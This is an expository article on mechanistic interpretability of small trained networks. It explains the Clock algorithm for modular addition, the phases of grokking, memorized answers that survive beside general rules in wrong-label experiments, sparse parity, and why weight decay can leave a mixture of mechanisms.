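# Coexisting and redundant mechanisms in small trained neural networks

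## Modular addition and what a cleaned-up network looks like

A trained neural network can have more than one way of producing its answers. It may store memorized answers alongside a general rule, or run two procedures that do the same work. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which computation a trained network performs. They study such cases mostly in very small networks, because they can follow the whole computation from input to output. They call a part of a network a mechanism, or circuit, if it turns inputs into output scores by an identifiable procedure.

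The usual task is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. Hours on a clock work this way with p = 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun et al., 2023) compares models trained on this task to the fruit flies studied in neuroscience, whose brains are small enough to map connection by connection. With p = 113, there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so an experimenter can test a trained network on all of them. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no hint that 5 comes after 4, so it can learn any order among the numbers only from the sums.

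Under favourable conditions, training on this task ends with one tidy algorithm. That end state is the standard against which researchers describe untidier networks.

### The network and its training

Most later work starts from the network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. It is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind today's language models, and it takes three symbols as input: a, b and an equals sign. The embedding is a lookup table that gives each number a list of 128 values. The attention layer has four units called heads, which copy information from the positions of a and b to the position of the equals sign, in proportions that depend on the values of a and b. Each of the 512 neurons in the next layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum, or zero if the sum is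 negative. A final matrix converts the neurons' outputs into 113 logits, one score for each candidate answer, and the network's answer is the candidate with the highest logit. The margin is the gap between the logit of the right answer and the highest logit of a wrong one.

Training adjusts the weights, the numbers in all these tables and matrices, to lower the loss. The loss is near zero when the network gives the right answer a probability close to 1, and it grows as that probability shrinks. Experimenters train the network on some of the pairs and hold back the rest. Training loss is measured on the training pairs and test loss on the held-back pairs. A network that has merely memorized its examples has a low training loss and a high test loss. Weight decay also shrinks all weights a little at every step, so only those that keep reducing the loss stay large.

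Nanda and colleagues set p to 113 and trained on 30% of the pairs for 40,000 epochs, using the AdamW optimizer with a weight decay of 1. Each epoch, or pass through the training set, updated the weights once. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low for around 10,000 epochs before climbing to nearly 100%.

In grokking, a network starts to perform well on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first described this. In the paper's best-known example, a transformer trained on half of all division problems modulo 97 fitted those problems in under 1,000 steps, showed very little sign of generalizing before step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to do as well on the other half.

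### The Clock algorithm

Nanda and colleagues called the procedure they found Fourier multiplication. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described it in three steps and named it the Clock algorithm, which is now its common name.

The first step places each number on a circle. For a whole number k, the frequency is w_k = 2πk/p. The number a sits at the angle w_k·a, with coordinates cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a). A wall clock has p = 12 and k = 1. With a larger k, counting from 0 to p goes round the circle k times. This step requires no calculation from the network, because the embedding is a lookup table that can store the coordinates.

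The second step adds the two angles. The network holds coordinates and has no direct access to angles, so it needs the addition formulas from trigonometry. Write θ for the angle w_k·a and φ for the angle w_k·b, so that θ + φ is the angle w_k(a+b). Then:

cos(θ + φ) = cos θ · cos φ − sin θ · sin φ

sin(θ + φ) = sin θ · cos φ + cos θ · sin φ

Each term multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. This multiplication is the hard part for a network built largely out of weighted sums, and the attention layer and the neurons perform it together. Full turns around the circle leave the coordinates unchanged, so the network needs no separate step to find the remainder after division by p.

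In the third step the network compares the result with every candidate answer c:

cos(w_k(a+b−c)) = cos(w_k(a+b))·cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a+b))·sin(w_k c)

Because cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) are fixed for each candidate c, the right-hand side is a weighted sum that the last matrix can compute. The result equals 1 when c is the correct answer and is smaller for every other c, provided k and p have no common factor.

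In the sum 10 + 3 on the clock face, with k = 1, 10 is at 300° and has the coordinates (0.5, −0.866), while 3 is at 90° and has the coordinates (0, 1). The addition formulas give a cosine of 0.5·0 − (−0.866)·1 = 0.866 and a sine of (−0.866)·0 + 0.5·1 = 0.5. Those are the coordinates of 30°, which is one o'clock. The candidate c = 1 scores 0.866·0.866 + 0.5·0.5 = 1. The candidate c = 2, at 60°, scores 0.866·0.5 + 0.5·0.866 = 0.866, as does c = 12. The candidate c = 7, on the opposite side of the circle from c = 1, scores −1.

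The right answer scores highest, but only by 0.134. Adding a second circle with k = 5, on which neighbouring hours lie 150° apart, raises this margin to 1. The right answer scores 1 on the new circle too, for a total of 2. Its neighbours 12 and 2 score −0.866 on the new circle, which cancels their 0.866 on the old one. The best wrong candidates are now 11 and 3, each with a total of 1.

With 113 numbers on the circle the crowding is far worse. On any single frequency the closest rival scores 0.998, which leaves a margin of less than 0.002. For k = 14 that rival lies 8 places from the right answer, and a candidate 16 places away still scores 0.994. Adding k = 35 removes the first problem, because the candidate 8 places away scores −0.990 there, but the one 16 places away scores 0.961. A third frequency, k = 52, is negative at that distance. The logit of a candidate c is therefore a weighted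 sum of cosines,

logit(c) ≈ Σ α_k cos(w_k(a+b−c)),

taken over a few values of k, with α_k as the weight of each. At the right answer every cosine peaks at once; elsewhere the peaks of some meet the troughs of others. A network could also widen its margin by scaling up a single cosine, but this takes larger weights, and weight decay penalizes those. Pearce and colleagues give this as the reason why trained networks use several frequencies.

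### The evidence that the network works this way

The frequencies that a network uses are called its key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found five in their main network: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A sixth was visible in the embedding, but the later layers made no significant use of it. Four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, each had three or four key frequencies, mostly different ones.

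He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain the choice of frequencies as a competition inside each neuron. All frequencies grow from small random values, and the one that starts out largest, with its input and output waves best aligned, outgrows the rest. Their network has no attention layer, uses p = 23, and was trained on every pair in the main experiments. Each of its 512 neurons ended up with a single frequency, but together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies that exist for p = 23. So networks that run the Clock algorithm often have a short list of key frequencies, but the algorithm doesn't require one. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) instead derives the dominant frequencies from statistics of the training pairs.

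A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits. A good fit could still mislead, so Nanda and colleagues also used ablation, which means deleting or replacing part of a network to see what changes. Deleting any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss significantly, while deleting everything except the five key frequencies lowered it by 70%, from about 2.4·10⁻⁷ to 7.2·10⁻⁸. They also removed from the neurons' output the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of these frequencies. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from spreading probability evenly over all 113 answers, so the network could not do the task with what remained.

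The result has held up well in later networks of the same design. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, trained such transformers on modular arithmetic written in two artificial vocabularies that shared no symbols. In all 100 networks they analysed, deleting the selected frequencies cut accuracy by at least 96 percentage points. They analysed only networks that had reached 98% accuracy on held-out pairs.

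### Three phases of training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it earlier in the same training run. They wrote the logits at each stage as a sum of waves in a and b, and defined two measures by deleting some of the waves.

Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything except a constant and the waves at the key frequencies. It measures how well the general rule would do on its own. If restricted loss is low while test loss is high, the network already contains a working rule, but something else is interfering with its answers.

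Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after the opposite deletion, which removes only the key frequencies. It measures how well the network can answer its training examples without the rule. A memorized list has no regular pattern, so it should be spread thinly over all frequencies, and removing the five key ones should have little effect on it. Low excluded loss therefore suggests memorized answers, and rising excluded loss means the network has come to depend on the rule even for examples it had once memorized.

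| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | stays high | stays high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | stays high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

Training loss falls during memorization and stays flat through circuit formation, so the usual two loss curves show no change for 8,000 epochs. Over that period the sum of the squared weights falls smoothly, then it falls sharply during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the rule forms gradually and well before the jump in test performance. The jump comes when weight decay removes the memorized answers, which the network no longer needs and which add more to the sum of squared weights than the rule does. In line with this, deleting everything but the key frequencies from the half-trained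 network improved its accuracy.

The boundaries between the phases are less sharp than the table suggests. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, reexamined the 500 public snapshots of this training run. At epoch 9,400, where cleanup officially starts, the network already answered 51% of the test pairs correctly. The key frequencies' share of the variance in the logits was 2.8% at epoch 2,400, rose from 10% to 90% between epochs 5,400 and 11,400, and was 96.9% at epoch 40,000. They calculate that most of the fall in test loss happened between epochs 2,390 and 9,830, almost entirely within the period that Nanda and colleagues describe as flat. The network builds the rule and clears away the memorized answers during overlapping periods, and the published epochs mark points in a gradual change. Both measures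 also require the key frequencies of the finished network, so nobody can compute them for a run whose outcome is still unknown.

He and colleagues divide the process differently. They trained their small network on 75% of the pairs with a weight decay of 2 and saw memorization followed by two stages of generalization. In the first of these two stages, the weights were still growing overall, while weight decay pruned each neuron down to its winning frequency and test loss dropped sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay dominated and slowly pushed test accuracy towards 100%. Total weight fell during circuit formation, the comparable stage in the other network, so it is a poor measure of how far cleanup has progressed. In both accounts, weight decay drives the cleanup.

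### How far the result depends on weight decay and data

Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking when they trained without weight decay or any other regularization (pressure towards simpler solutions). Excluded loss never rose in that run, which suggests that the rule did not form. With weight decay on, the outcome depended on the amount of data. Networks that trained on 30% to 50% of the pairs grokked. At 60% or more they generalized immediately, and at 10% or 20% they had still not generalized after 40,000 epochs. Nanda and colleagues' explanation is that a memorized list grows with every training example while the rule stays the same size, so beyond some amount of data the rule is the simpler way to reach a given loss.

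Delayed generalization does not require weight decay, however. Power and colleagues used none in their million-step run. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) argues from a simplified model that the delay can persist without weight decay, and that regularization determines whether the network can reach a given level of test performance. Still, Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data needed on another task, compared with most other interventions. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) ranks it as the dominant influence, but effective only within a middle range. Pearce and colleagues report that a network with too little weight decay keeps relying on its memorized answers, while one with too much learns nothing.

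A network can also generalize without being cleaned up. Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. With a fifth of the neurons off at any time, the networks still grokked and reached about 99.6% test accuracy, nearly the same as the standard network. But they used eight or nine key frequencies, their embeddings were not concentrated on those frequencies, and the sum of cosines explained only 71% to 74% of the variance in their logits. Nanda and colleagues suspect this is because training had not run long enough and because dropout inherently forces a network to keep spare capacity.

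### What counts as clean

As a working definition, a network is clean if one procedure accounts for its outputs, deleting everything else does not harm its performance, and nothing in it is specific to its training examples.

The standard network meets the first two conditions well. The five frequencies count as one procedure here, since the network performs the same steps on each and adds up the results, and the deletion experiments clearly support the second condition. The last condition is harder to check. Equal accuracy on training and test pairs does not show that it holds, because a memorized answer that agrees with the rule changes no prediction. Deleting the remainder lowered the loss, so it had been slightly harmful, but this does not show whether it held memorized answers or something else.

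The same training procedure does not always produce equally orderly networks, either. Fuentes and colleagues report on six retrained copies of the network. All reached 100% training accuracy, but at epoch 40,000 only three answered all 12,769 pairs correctly, and the least accurate got 68 wrong.

Networks depart from the clean case in three ways. First, memorized answers to particular training examples can remain in the weights after the network has learned the rule, either because training stopped early or because the pressure to remove them was too weak. Second, a network can contain several mechanisms at once. Each may affect some of the outputs, or one may duplicate another, so that deleting it changes nothing and an ablation wrongly suggests that it was unused. Third, a network can learn a different algorithm because a setting changed, so it might pass every test of cleanliness and still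 not contain the Clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues found that a transformer with its attention held constant computes modular addition by what they named the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles.

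## Memorized answers that survive beside a general rule

After a network learns a general rule, the memorized answers that remain in its weights may still determine some of its outputs, or they may be too weak to determine any. A network may also have only memorized answers because it never learned a general rule.

A memorized answer normally agrees with the rule, so researchers put mistakes into the training data to tell the two apart. For example, a network learning addition modulo 97 might be trained on the false equation 3 + 4 = 61. If it then answers 61 for 3 + 4, it must have memorized that example, because the rule gives 7.

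### Training with wrong labels

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, trained a two-layer network without attention on addition modulo 97. Each of its 500 neurons adds a weight that depends on the first number to a weight that depends on the second, then squares the sum. The logits are weighted sums of the neurons' outputs. Doshi and colleagues trained the network on half of the 9,409 possible pairs and replaced 35% of the training answers with random numbers, leaving about 3,060 correct examples and 1,650 corrupted ones.

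Without weight decay or any other regularization, the trained network reproduced nearly all its training answers, including the wrong ones, and also answered nearly all the held-out pairs correctly. In the corrupted examples that Doshi and colleagues plot, the false label and the true sum both have distinctly higher logits than the other answers. The false label has the higher logit of the two, so the network outputs it, but the true sum's high logit shows that the general rule still contributes on examples that contradict it.

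This result follows partly from the experiment's design. A network trained on clean data can drop its memorized answers once it has learned the rule, without increasing its training loss. Wrong labels prevent this because the network can fit them only by memorizing them. The experiment therefore shows that one network can hold both memorized answers and a general rule, but not how often networks trained on clean data do.

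### Periodic and non-periodic neurons

For this kind of network there is a known formula for weights that solve the task, and it shows what a neuron that serves the rule should look like. Each neuron has one frequency w_k and two shifts, s and t. Its weights are cos(w_k a + s) for the first number, cos(w_k b + t) for the second and cos(w_k c + s + t) for the candidate answer c. Squaring the sum of the first two produces, among other terms, their product:

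2·cos(w_k a + s)·cos(w_k b + t) = cos(w_k(a+b) + s + t) + cos(w_k(a−b) + s − t)

Multiplying the first term on the right by the weight for c gives ½·cos(w_k(a+b−c)) plus a term that still contains the shifts. The shifts vary randomly across neurons, so every term that contains them averages out over many neurons. This leaves the same sum of cosines that the Clock algorithm produces.

A neuron that serves the rule should therefore have weights that rise and fall as a regular wave. Doshi and colleagues measure this with the inverse participation ratio (IPR), which they borrow from physics. Any list of 97 weights can be written as a sum of waves. If r_j is the share of the list's squared size that belongs to wave j, then

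IPR = Σ r_j²

A list made of a single wave scores 1, one split equally between two waves scores 0.5, and one spread evenly over all 97 waves scores about 0.01. A neuron's score is the average of the scores of its three lists of weights.

In the network that held both the rule and the wrong labels, the neurons' periodicity scores clustered around two values, one high and one low. Doshi and colleagues suspected that the high-scoring neurons carried the rule and the low-scoring ones the memorized labels. They tested this by deleting neurons one at a time. When they started with the least periodic neurons, the network reproduced steadily fewer of the wrong labels, while its accuracy on held-back pairs and correctly labelled training pairs stayed high. Overall training accuracy settled near 65%, the share of training labels that were correct. When they started with the most periodic neurons, accuracy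 on held-back pairs fell, but the network kept reproducing the wrong labels.

Deleting each group of neurons in turn gives much stronger evidence than deleting only one. Removing the low-scoring neurons erased the memorized wrong labels, so those neurons were not merely unimportant. Removing the high-scoring neurons erased the rule but left the wrong labels, so the network did not need them for every answer.

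Still, a low-scoring neuron may do more than memorize. With a limited number of neurons, the unwanted terms in the formula do not average out completely, and in networks with little or no weight decay, the low-scoring neurons also help cancel the remainder. Deleting them removes this correction along with the memorized labels, so the test loss moves up and down as pruning proceeds. The effect does not show in accuracy, which depends only on which logit is highest.

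### Phases of memorization and generalization

Doshi and colleagues repeated the training with 17 training set sizes and 19 corruption levels, and sorted the networks by their accuracies. Their thresholds at 35% corruption are as follows.

| Phase | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Treatment of the wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | at least 90% | at least 90% | mostly memorized |
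| Partial inversion | at least 90% | 70% to 90% | some memorized, others answered with the true sum |
| Full inversion | at least 90% | below 70% | answered with the true sum |
| Memorization | below 90% | at least 90% | memorized, without a working rule in the output |
| Forgetting or confusion | below 90% | below 90% | not reliably memorized |

"Inversion" is the unusual result of test accuracy being higher than training accuracy. The network scores badly on the corrupted training examples because it gives the correct sum instead of the wrong label.

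The thresholds work poorly when few labels are wrong. When 5% of labels are wrong, a network that ignored all of the wrong ones would reach 95% training accuracy and count as coexistence.

With half the pairs in training, raising weight decay moved the network through most of the phases in the table. A value of 0 gave coexistence, 5 gave partial inversion and 15 gave full inversion. At 20 the network reached full inversion and then entered the forgetting phase, in which its weights kept shrinking until it was guessing on all pairs. Confusion instead occurs when very strong dropout leaves the network too little capacity, so it never fits its examples. The memorization phase appeared when the training set was very small or the share of wrong labels very high.

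Wrong labels also make cleanup visible in the training accuracy. Under regularization, the networks first reached high accuracy on both training and test pairs. Later, their training accuracy dropped abruptly from 100% to the share of correct labels as they lost the memorized wrong answers. In a network trained on clean data, losing the memorized answers leaves training accuracy at 100%.

### How weight decay, dropout and BatchNorm differ

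Increasing either weight decay or dropout changed the neurons themselves. Fewer had low scores and more had high scores, until almost no memorizing neurons were left. Doshi and colleagues explain the effect of dropout by duplication. The rule needs only 49 frequencies for p = 97, so 500 neurons can hold several copies of each. These copies let the rule survive when some neurons are switched off, but memorized labels have no spare copies.

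BatchNorm instead left the memorizing neurons in place but gave them little influence on the output. This common technique rescales each neuron's output to a standard range and then applies a learned multiplier. In networks with 65% of the pairs in training and 20% of the labels corrupted, it hardly changed the distribution of IPR scores, and the low-scoring neurons persisted even in full inversion. But the multipliers were larger for periodic neurons and smaller for the others. Such a network is a clear example of inert residue, because its outputs follow the rule although many of its neurons still have the non-periodic weights that go with memorization. BatchNorm was not the only influence in these runs, since training on small batches of examples also favoured the rule without it.

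These results depend on the type of network and the loss function. Doshi and colleagues found that one-layer transformers and three-layer networks required weight decay for full inversion. In these networks, dropout mostly led to confusion, and BatchNorm led only to coexistence. Even in the two-layer network, only a narrow range of weight decay values produced inversion when cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, replaced the squared-error loss of the main experiments.

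### Whether rule and memory occupy separate parts

Doshi and colleagues conclude that the network uses distinct and independent sub-networks for the rule and the memorized labels. Later work complicates this picture.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113 with up to 80% wrong labels. Most of their networks used neurons that output zero for negative sums, as in the standard transformer. They split each neuron in two instead of deleting whole neurons. They found the strongest frequency in the neuron's output weights, kept only that frequency from all three of its lists of weights in one network, and put everything else into a second. The first network reached near-perfect test accuracy even when 80% of the training labels were wrong. The second still reproduced most of the wrong labels and contributed little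 to the rule.

Before the split, the most heavily corrupted networks performed poorly on held-back pairs. By the thresholds in the table above, a network like this could count as pure memorization, even though it contained an almost complete rule masked by the memorized labels. Low test accuracy is therefore weak evidence that no rule has formed. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) give a more certain example of pure memorization in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They trained transformers on completely random labels, so there was no rule to find.

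Liu and Lu also tried deleting whole neurons by their IPR scores, but this improved test accuracy far less than splitting them. Splitting only the best neurons also fell short of splitting the whole network, so the discarded neurons must have carried part of the rule. In sufficiently wide networks, the neurons chosen as best for the rule did not overlap with those sufficient for the wrong labels. This is consistent with two sub-networks, but each group of neurons did more than the function it was selected for.

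Another of their tests doesn't require choosing frequencies. After training, they replaced the neurons' activation function with a different one, such as squaring, without changing any weights. Test accuracy held steady or rose, while accuracy on the wrong labels fell. Apparently the memorized labels, but not the general rule, depended on the exact shape of the activation function.

Liu and Lu point out that the splitting method has limits. The outputs of the two partial networks do not add up to the output of the original, because a neuron's response to a sum differs from the sum of its responses. The method also requires knowing in advance that the rule is periodic. The separation was much less complete in a transformer. When Liu and Lu kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in its final matrix, test accuracy rose from 76.8% to 87.8%, but the network still reproduced 36.8% of the memorized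 wrong labels, down from 100%.

In deeper networks, memorized answers can depend on the rule. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a four-layer transformer on ordinary addition of four-digit numbers, with wrong labels on 5% of the examples. The network learned the rule first and for a while gave correct answers even to the mislabeled examples. It later switched to the wrong labels.

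Du and colleagues then converted the network's internal values after each layer directly into logits, skipping the remaining layers, and looked at the first digit of the answer. One layer before the end, the top candidate on corrupted examples was the correct digit about half the time and the memorized digit about 10% of the time, which is close to chance. After the last layer, it was nearly always the memorized digit. So the network first worked towards the right answer and then overwrote it. Individual neurons changed little. For the false example 3536 + 4028 = 6108, the most influential neuron's output fell from 2.07 before memorization to 0.18 after it, but its general pattern over other sums stayed much the same.

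Du and colleagues' second task used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which require the network to identify the mentor first. Erasing the mentor's identity from the network's internal values substantially impaired recall of memorized wrong answers, even though a memorized answer to the whole question should not depend on knowing the mentor. The erasure impaired correct answers more.

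This is hard to reconcile with two independent sub-networks, and with Doshi and colleagues' finding that memorized wrong labels survive after the periodic neurons are pruned. Several differences between the settings could explain the conflict. A two-layer network has no later layer to overwrite a finished answer. Du and colleagues also used a much lower share of wrong labels, and their networks learned the rule before the exceptions, whereas grokking networks memorize first.

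### Residue in the standard network

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed was trained only on correct labels and went through cleanup, the phase of training that removes memorized answers. Keeping only the key frequencies in its logits lowered its loss of 2.4·10⁻⁷ by 70%, which shows that some memorization remained.

Ablations elsewhere in the network had a similar effect. Limiting the neurons' output to the ten directions that carry the key frequencies halved the loss, to 1.19·10⁻⁷. In a stricter version, Nanda and colleagues took the 433 of the 512 neurons that closely follow a single frequency and kept only the terms for the cosine and sine of the summed angle in each neuron's output. The loss fell by 77%, to 5.54·10⁻⁸.

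These are large relative changes in a tiny loss. At such low values, the loss falls by 70% if the gap between the right answer and every wrong one grows by about 1.2. A loss of 2.4·10⁻⁷ corresponds to gaps of roughly 15 to 20, so the residue slightly lowers the network's confidence but is far too weak to change an answer.

The residue could be small errors in how the network carries out the rule rather than memorized answers, since these ablations would remove both. Memorized answers should raise the correct logit only on training pairs.

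Residue is sometimes harmful. When Liu and Lu applied their splitting method to two-layer networks trained on clean data, test accuracy generally rose, particularly in large networks. In those networks, the material outside the dominant frequencies had been causing wrong answers.

### Measuring memorization as a remainder

Unlike restricted and excluded loss, a measure that Varma and colleagues use does not depend on the key frequencies of the finished network. They collect the logits for every pair and every candidate answer into one long list, which has 113³, or about 1.4 million, entries. For each of the 56 possible frequencies they make a list of the same length with the entries cos(w_k(a+b−c)). These 56 lists are at right angles to one another, so the network's logits can be projected onto each of them separately:

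rule part = Σ_k (Z · u_k) u_k

memorized part = Z − rule part

Here Z is the list of logits and u_k is the list of cosines for frequency k, scaled to length 1. The sum covers all 56 frequencies, so the measure can be used at any point in training.

In a randomly chosen run, the network had fitted its training pairs by step 200. By step 1,500, the rule contributed more to the correct logit than memorization did, about 2,000 steps before the test loss began to fall. This agrees with the account that the rule forms well before performance improves. Varma and colleagues also used the measure to confirm that certain networks relied almost entirely on the rule, checking that more than 95% of the size of the logits lay in the cosine directions.

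The measure is weak because it defines memorization as what is left after subtracting the general rule's contribution. Varma and colleagues define it this way because nobody knows what algorithm a memorizing network runs, and they assume that the rule and memorization are the only two mechanisms that matter. The measure therefore counts any other mechanism as memorization. For example, the Pizza algorithm is a general rule, but its logits also depend on the difference between a and b, so part of it would count as memorization.

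The measure also makes the opposite error, attributing memorized output to a general rule. The cosine lists depend only on a+b−c, the distance between a candidate and the right answer, so projecting onto them averages the logits over all pairs at the same distance, in either direction. Suppose a network has no rule, only a lookup table that adds 10 to the correct logit on the 30% of pairs it was trained on. The average addition over all pairs is 3. Apart from a small constant, the measure would assign 3 to the rule on every pair. It would assign the remainder to memorization, which is 7 on training pairs and −3 on held-back pairs.

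Varma and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect the measure to overestimate the rule and underestimate memorization whenever both are present, because both raise the correct logit on training pairs. They suspect this is why memorization sometimes appeared to lower the correct logit by a large amount in semi-grokking, where a network ends up with a mixture of the two. They add that the correct logit is not meaningful by itself, because the loss depends on how far it exceeds the other logits. They call the measure an imperfect proxy. It is better suited to following trends within a run than to measuring how much a given network has memorized.

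Wrong labels avoid the subtraction, because returning a particular false answer directly shows that the network memorized it. The drawback is that the training set then rewards the network for keeping such answers.

### Sparse parity

Modular addition is unusual in having a rule made of waves. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) studied sparse parity, a task whose rule doesn't involve waves. The input is a string of 40 values, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them. The network has to learn from examples which three matter. Merrill and colleagues trained a network with 1,000 neurons on 1,000 examples with weight decay, and it grokked.

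To find the neurons that determined the predictions, Merrill and colleagues removed those with the smallest input weights and looked for the smallest remaining set that left every prediction unchanged. This set shrank by orders of magnitude when test accuracy jumped. In five runs it ended with 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. Eight neurons can compute the answer, one for each combination of the three values, and Merrill and colleagues constructed a version with six. They suggest that the networks used something similar, although they inferred this from the sizes alone. A four-neuron solution also exists, but none of the runs reached it.

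The neurons in the final small set had weights about as large as the others' until shortly before the jump, when their weights grew rapidly and those of most other neurons decayed towards zero. The other neurons could reproduce the network's predictions by themselves before the jump, but not after it. Merrill and colleagues describe this as competition between a dense sub-network and a sparse one. By the end, the dense one is inert, at least on the inputs they tested. Researchers can check every possible input for modular addition, but here each input has 40 values, which gives about a trillion possible inputs, too many to check.

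Merrill and colleagues also doubt that the early, dense network only memorizes. Before grokking, their two-layer transformers trained on modular arithmetic scored near zero on unseen division problems but well above chance on unseen additions. Accuracy on addition matched the share of test pairs (a, b) for which the reversed pair (b, a) was in the training set. The networks had apparently learned that order does not matter in addition, and looked up the answer to the reversed pair. Varma and colleagues likewise distinguish memorization that gives both orders the same answer from memorization that does not, but treat both as memorization in their analysis.

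This symmetry can also prevent coexistence. Liu and Lu trained networks that use the same weights for the first and second number, so they must give (a, b) and (b, a) the same answer. These networks could not fit random wrong labels, which usually differ between the two orders. When Liu and Lu assigned the same wrong label to both orders, sufficiently wide networks memorized all the wrong labels and also generalized.

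Reversed pairs also affect how to interpret a low test accuracy. If 30% of all pairs are in the training set, a network that has memorized them and ignores order will answer about 30% of the held-back pairs correctly without computing any sums.

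## When the best available solution is a mixture

Varma and colleagues' theory of grokking implies that, under some conditions, the weights with the lowest total loss contain both memorized answers and a general rule. Further training would then remove neither mechanism, however long it continued.

### Why more data favours the general rule

Once a network answers all its training examples correctly, multiplying all its logits by a number above 1 lowers the loss further, because it widens every margin. But larger logits require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. Training settles where these two effects balance.

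Suppose two mechanisms in a network both give correct answers on the training data. A mechanism's efficiency is how large a logit it produces for a given size of weights. If the network relies more on the efficient mechanism and less on the other, it can produce the same logits with smaller weights, so the total loss falls even though training accuracy was already perfect. Varma and colleagues explain grokking this way. Their explanation requires a general rule that is more efficient than memorization but that the network learns more slowly.

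Varma and colleagues built a simulation to check that these conditions are sufficient. They replaced the network with two lookup tables, one for the rule and one for memorized answers, and trained only the strength of each. The simulation grokked when the rule needed half as much weight as memorization for the same logit and grew more slowly at first. When the rule needed twice as much weight, test loss never fell. When both tables learned at the same speed, test loss fell together with training loss. The efficiencies were set by hand, so the simulation does not explain why a rule would be more efficient than memorization.

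Nanda and colleagues point out that each new training example adds to a memorized list but not to the rule. Memorization should therefore become less efficient as the training set grows, while the rule stays equally efficient.

With fewer than five examples, say, memorizing them probably takes a smaller weight norm than building a rule. The two are equally efficient at some larger number of examples, called the critical dataset size. Below that size, weight decay favours memorized answers even over a perfect rule. A task with few possible inputs may never reach its critical size, because memorizing even the complete table takes only a small weight norm.

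The number of neurons required supports the same conclusion. In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, Tian (2025) proves that a two-layer network with squaring neurons and complex-valued weights can add modulo p with 2p − 2 neurons. Storing each pair in its own neuron takes p² neurons. For p = 113, the counts are 224 and 12,769.

### How the optimum divides the work

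Efficiency determines which mechanism the optimum favours, but not whether the less efficient one disappears. Varma and colleagues answer this in their Theorem D.4. Let mechanism i contribute w_i times a fixed set of logits, and let P_i be the norm, or overall size, of the weights it needs when w_i = 1. A lower P_i means higher efficiency. The theorem assumes that a mechanism's output grows as the κ-th power of its weights, so doubling the weights multiplies the output by 2^κ. Producing w_i then takes weights of size w_i^(1/κ)·P_i. The penalty is an L_q norm, which adds up the q-th powers of these sizes, and ordinary weight decay corresponds to q = 2. The total loss is

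L = L_train(Σ w_i) + (α/q) Σ (w_i^(1/κ) P_i)^q

where α is the strength of weight decay. The training loss depends only on the sum of the w_i, because the theorem assumes that all mechanisms produce identical logits on the training examples. The penalty alone therefore determines how the mechanisms share that sum:

- If κ ≥ q, only the most efficient mechanism survives, and w_i = 0 for every less efficient one.
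- If κ < q, all of them survive, with w_i ∝ P_i^(−qκ/(q−κ)).

A mechanism's penalty grows as w_i^(q/κ). When κ is below q, each additional unit of logit adds more penalty than the one before. The first units from an inefficient mechanism then add less penalty than the last units from an efficient one, so the optimum uses both. When κ is above q, each additional unit adds less penalty than the one before, so the total penalty is lowest when one mechanism produces all of the logit.

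In their simulation, Varma and colleagues used q = 2 and κ = 1.2, with P = 1 for the rule and P = 2 for memorization. The exponent is then −2.4/0.8 = −3. Since 2⁻³ = 1/8, the rule contributes 8 times as much as memorization. The table compares several ways of producing a total logit of 9. The penalties omit the common factor α/2, and the last column repeats the calculation with κ = 3.

| Logit from the rule | Logit from memorization | Penalty, κ = 1.2 | Penalty, κ = 3 |
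|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 38.9 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 1 | 36.0 | 8.0 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 61.3 | 13.6 |
| 1 | 8 | 129.0 | 17.0 |
| 0 | 9 | 155.8 | 17.3 |

With κ = 1.2, a ninth of the training logit stays memorized at the optimum, however long training lasts. Test accuracy is still perfect, because on a held-back pair the rule supports the right answer with a logit of 8, while the memorization table supports a wrong answer with a logit of 1. The mixture is visible only in the margin, which is 7 on held-back pairs and 9 on training pairs.

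The size of the residue depends strongly on κ. At κ = 1.8 the exponent is −18, and the same twofold difference in efficiency gives a ratio of about 262,000 to 1. Such a network is formally a mixture, but its memorized part has no practical effect.

With κ = 3 the optimum contains only the rule, but training may not reach it. Starting from pure memorization, shifting 0.1 of the logit to the rule raises the penalty from 17.3 to 17.4, although shifting a whole unit lowers it to 17.0. A purely memorizing network is therefore in a shallow local minimum. Varma and colleagues note that when the two mechanisms are about equally efficient, training might always lead to memorization because the network learns it first, or the outcome might depend on the random starting weights.

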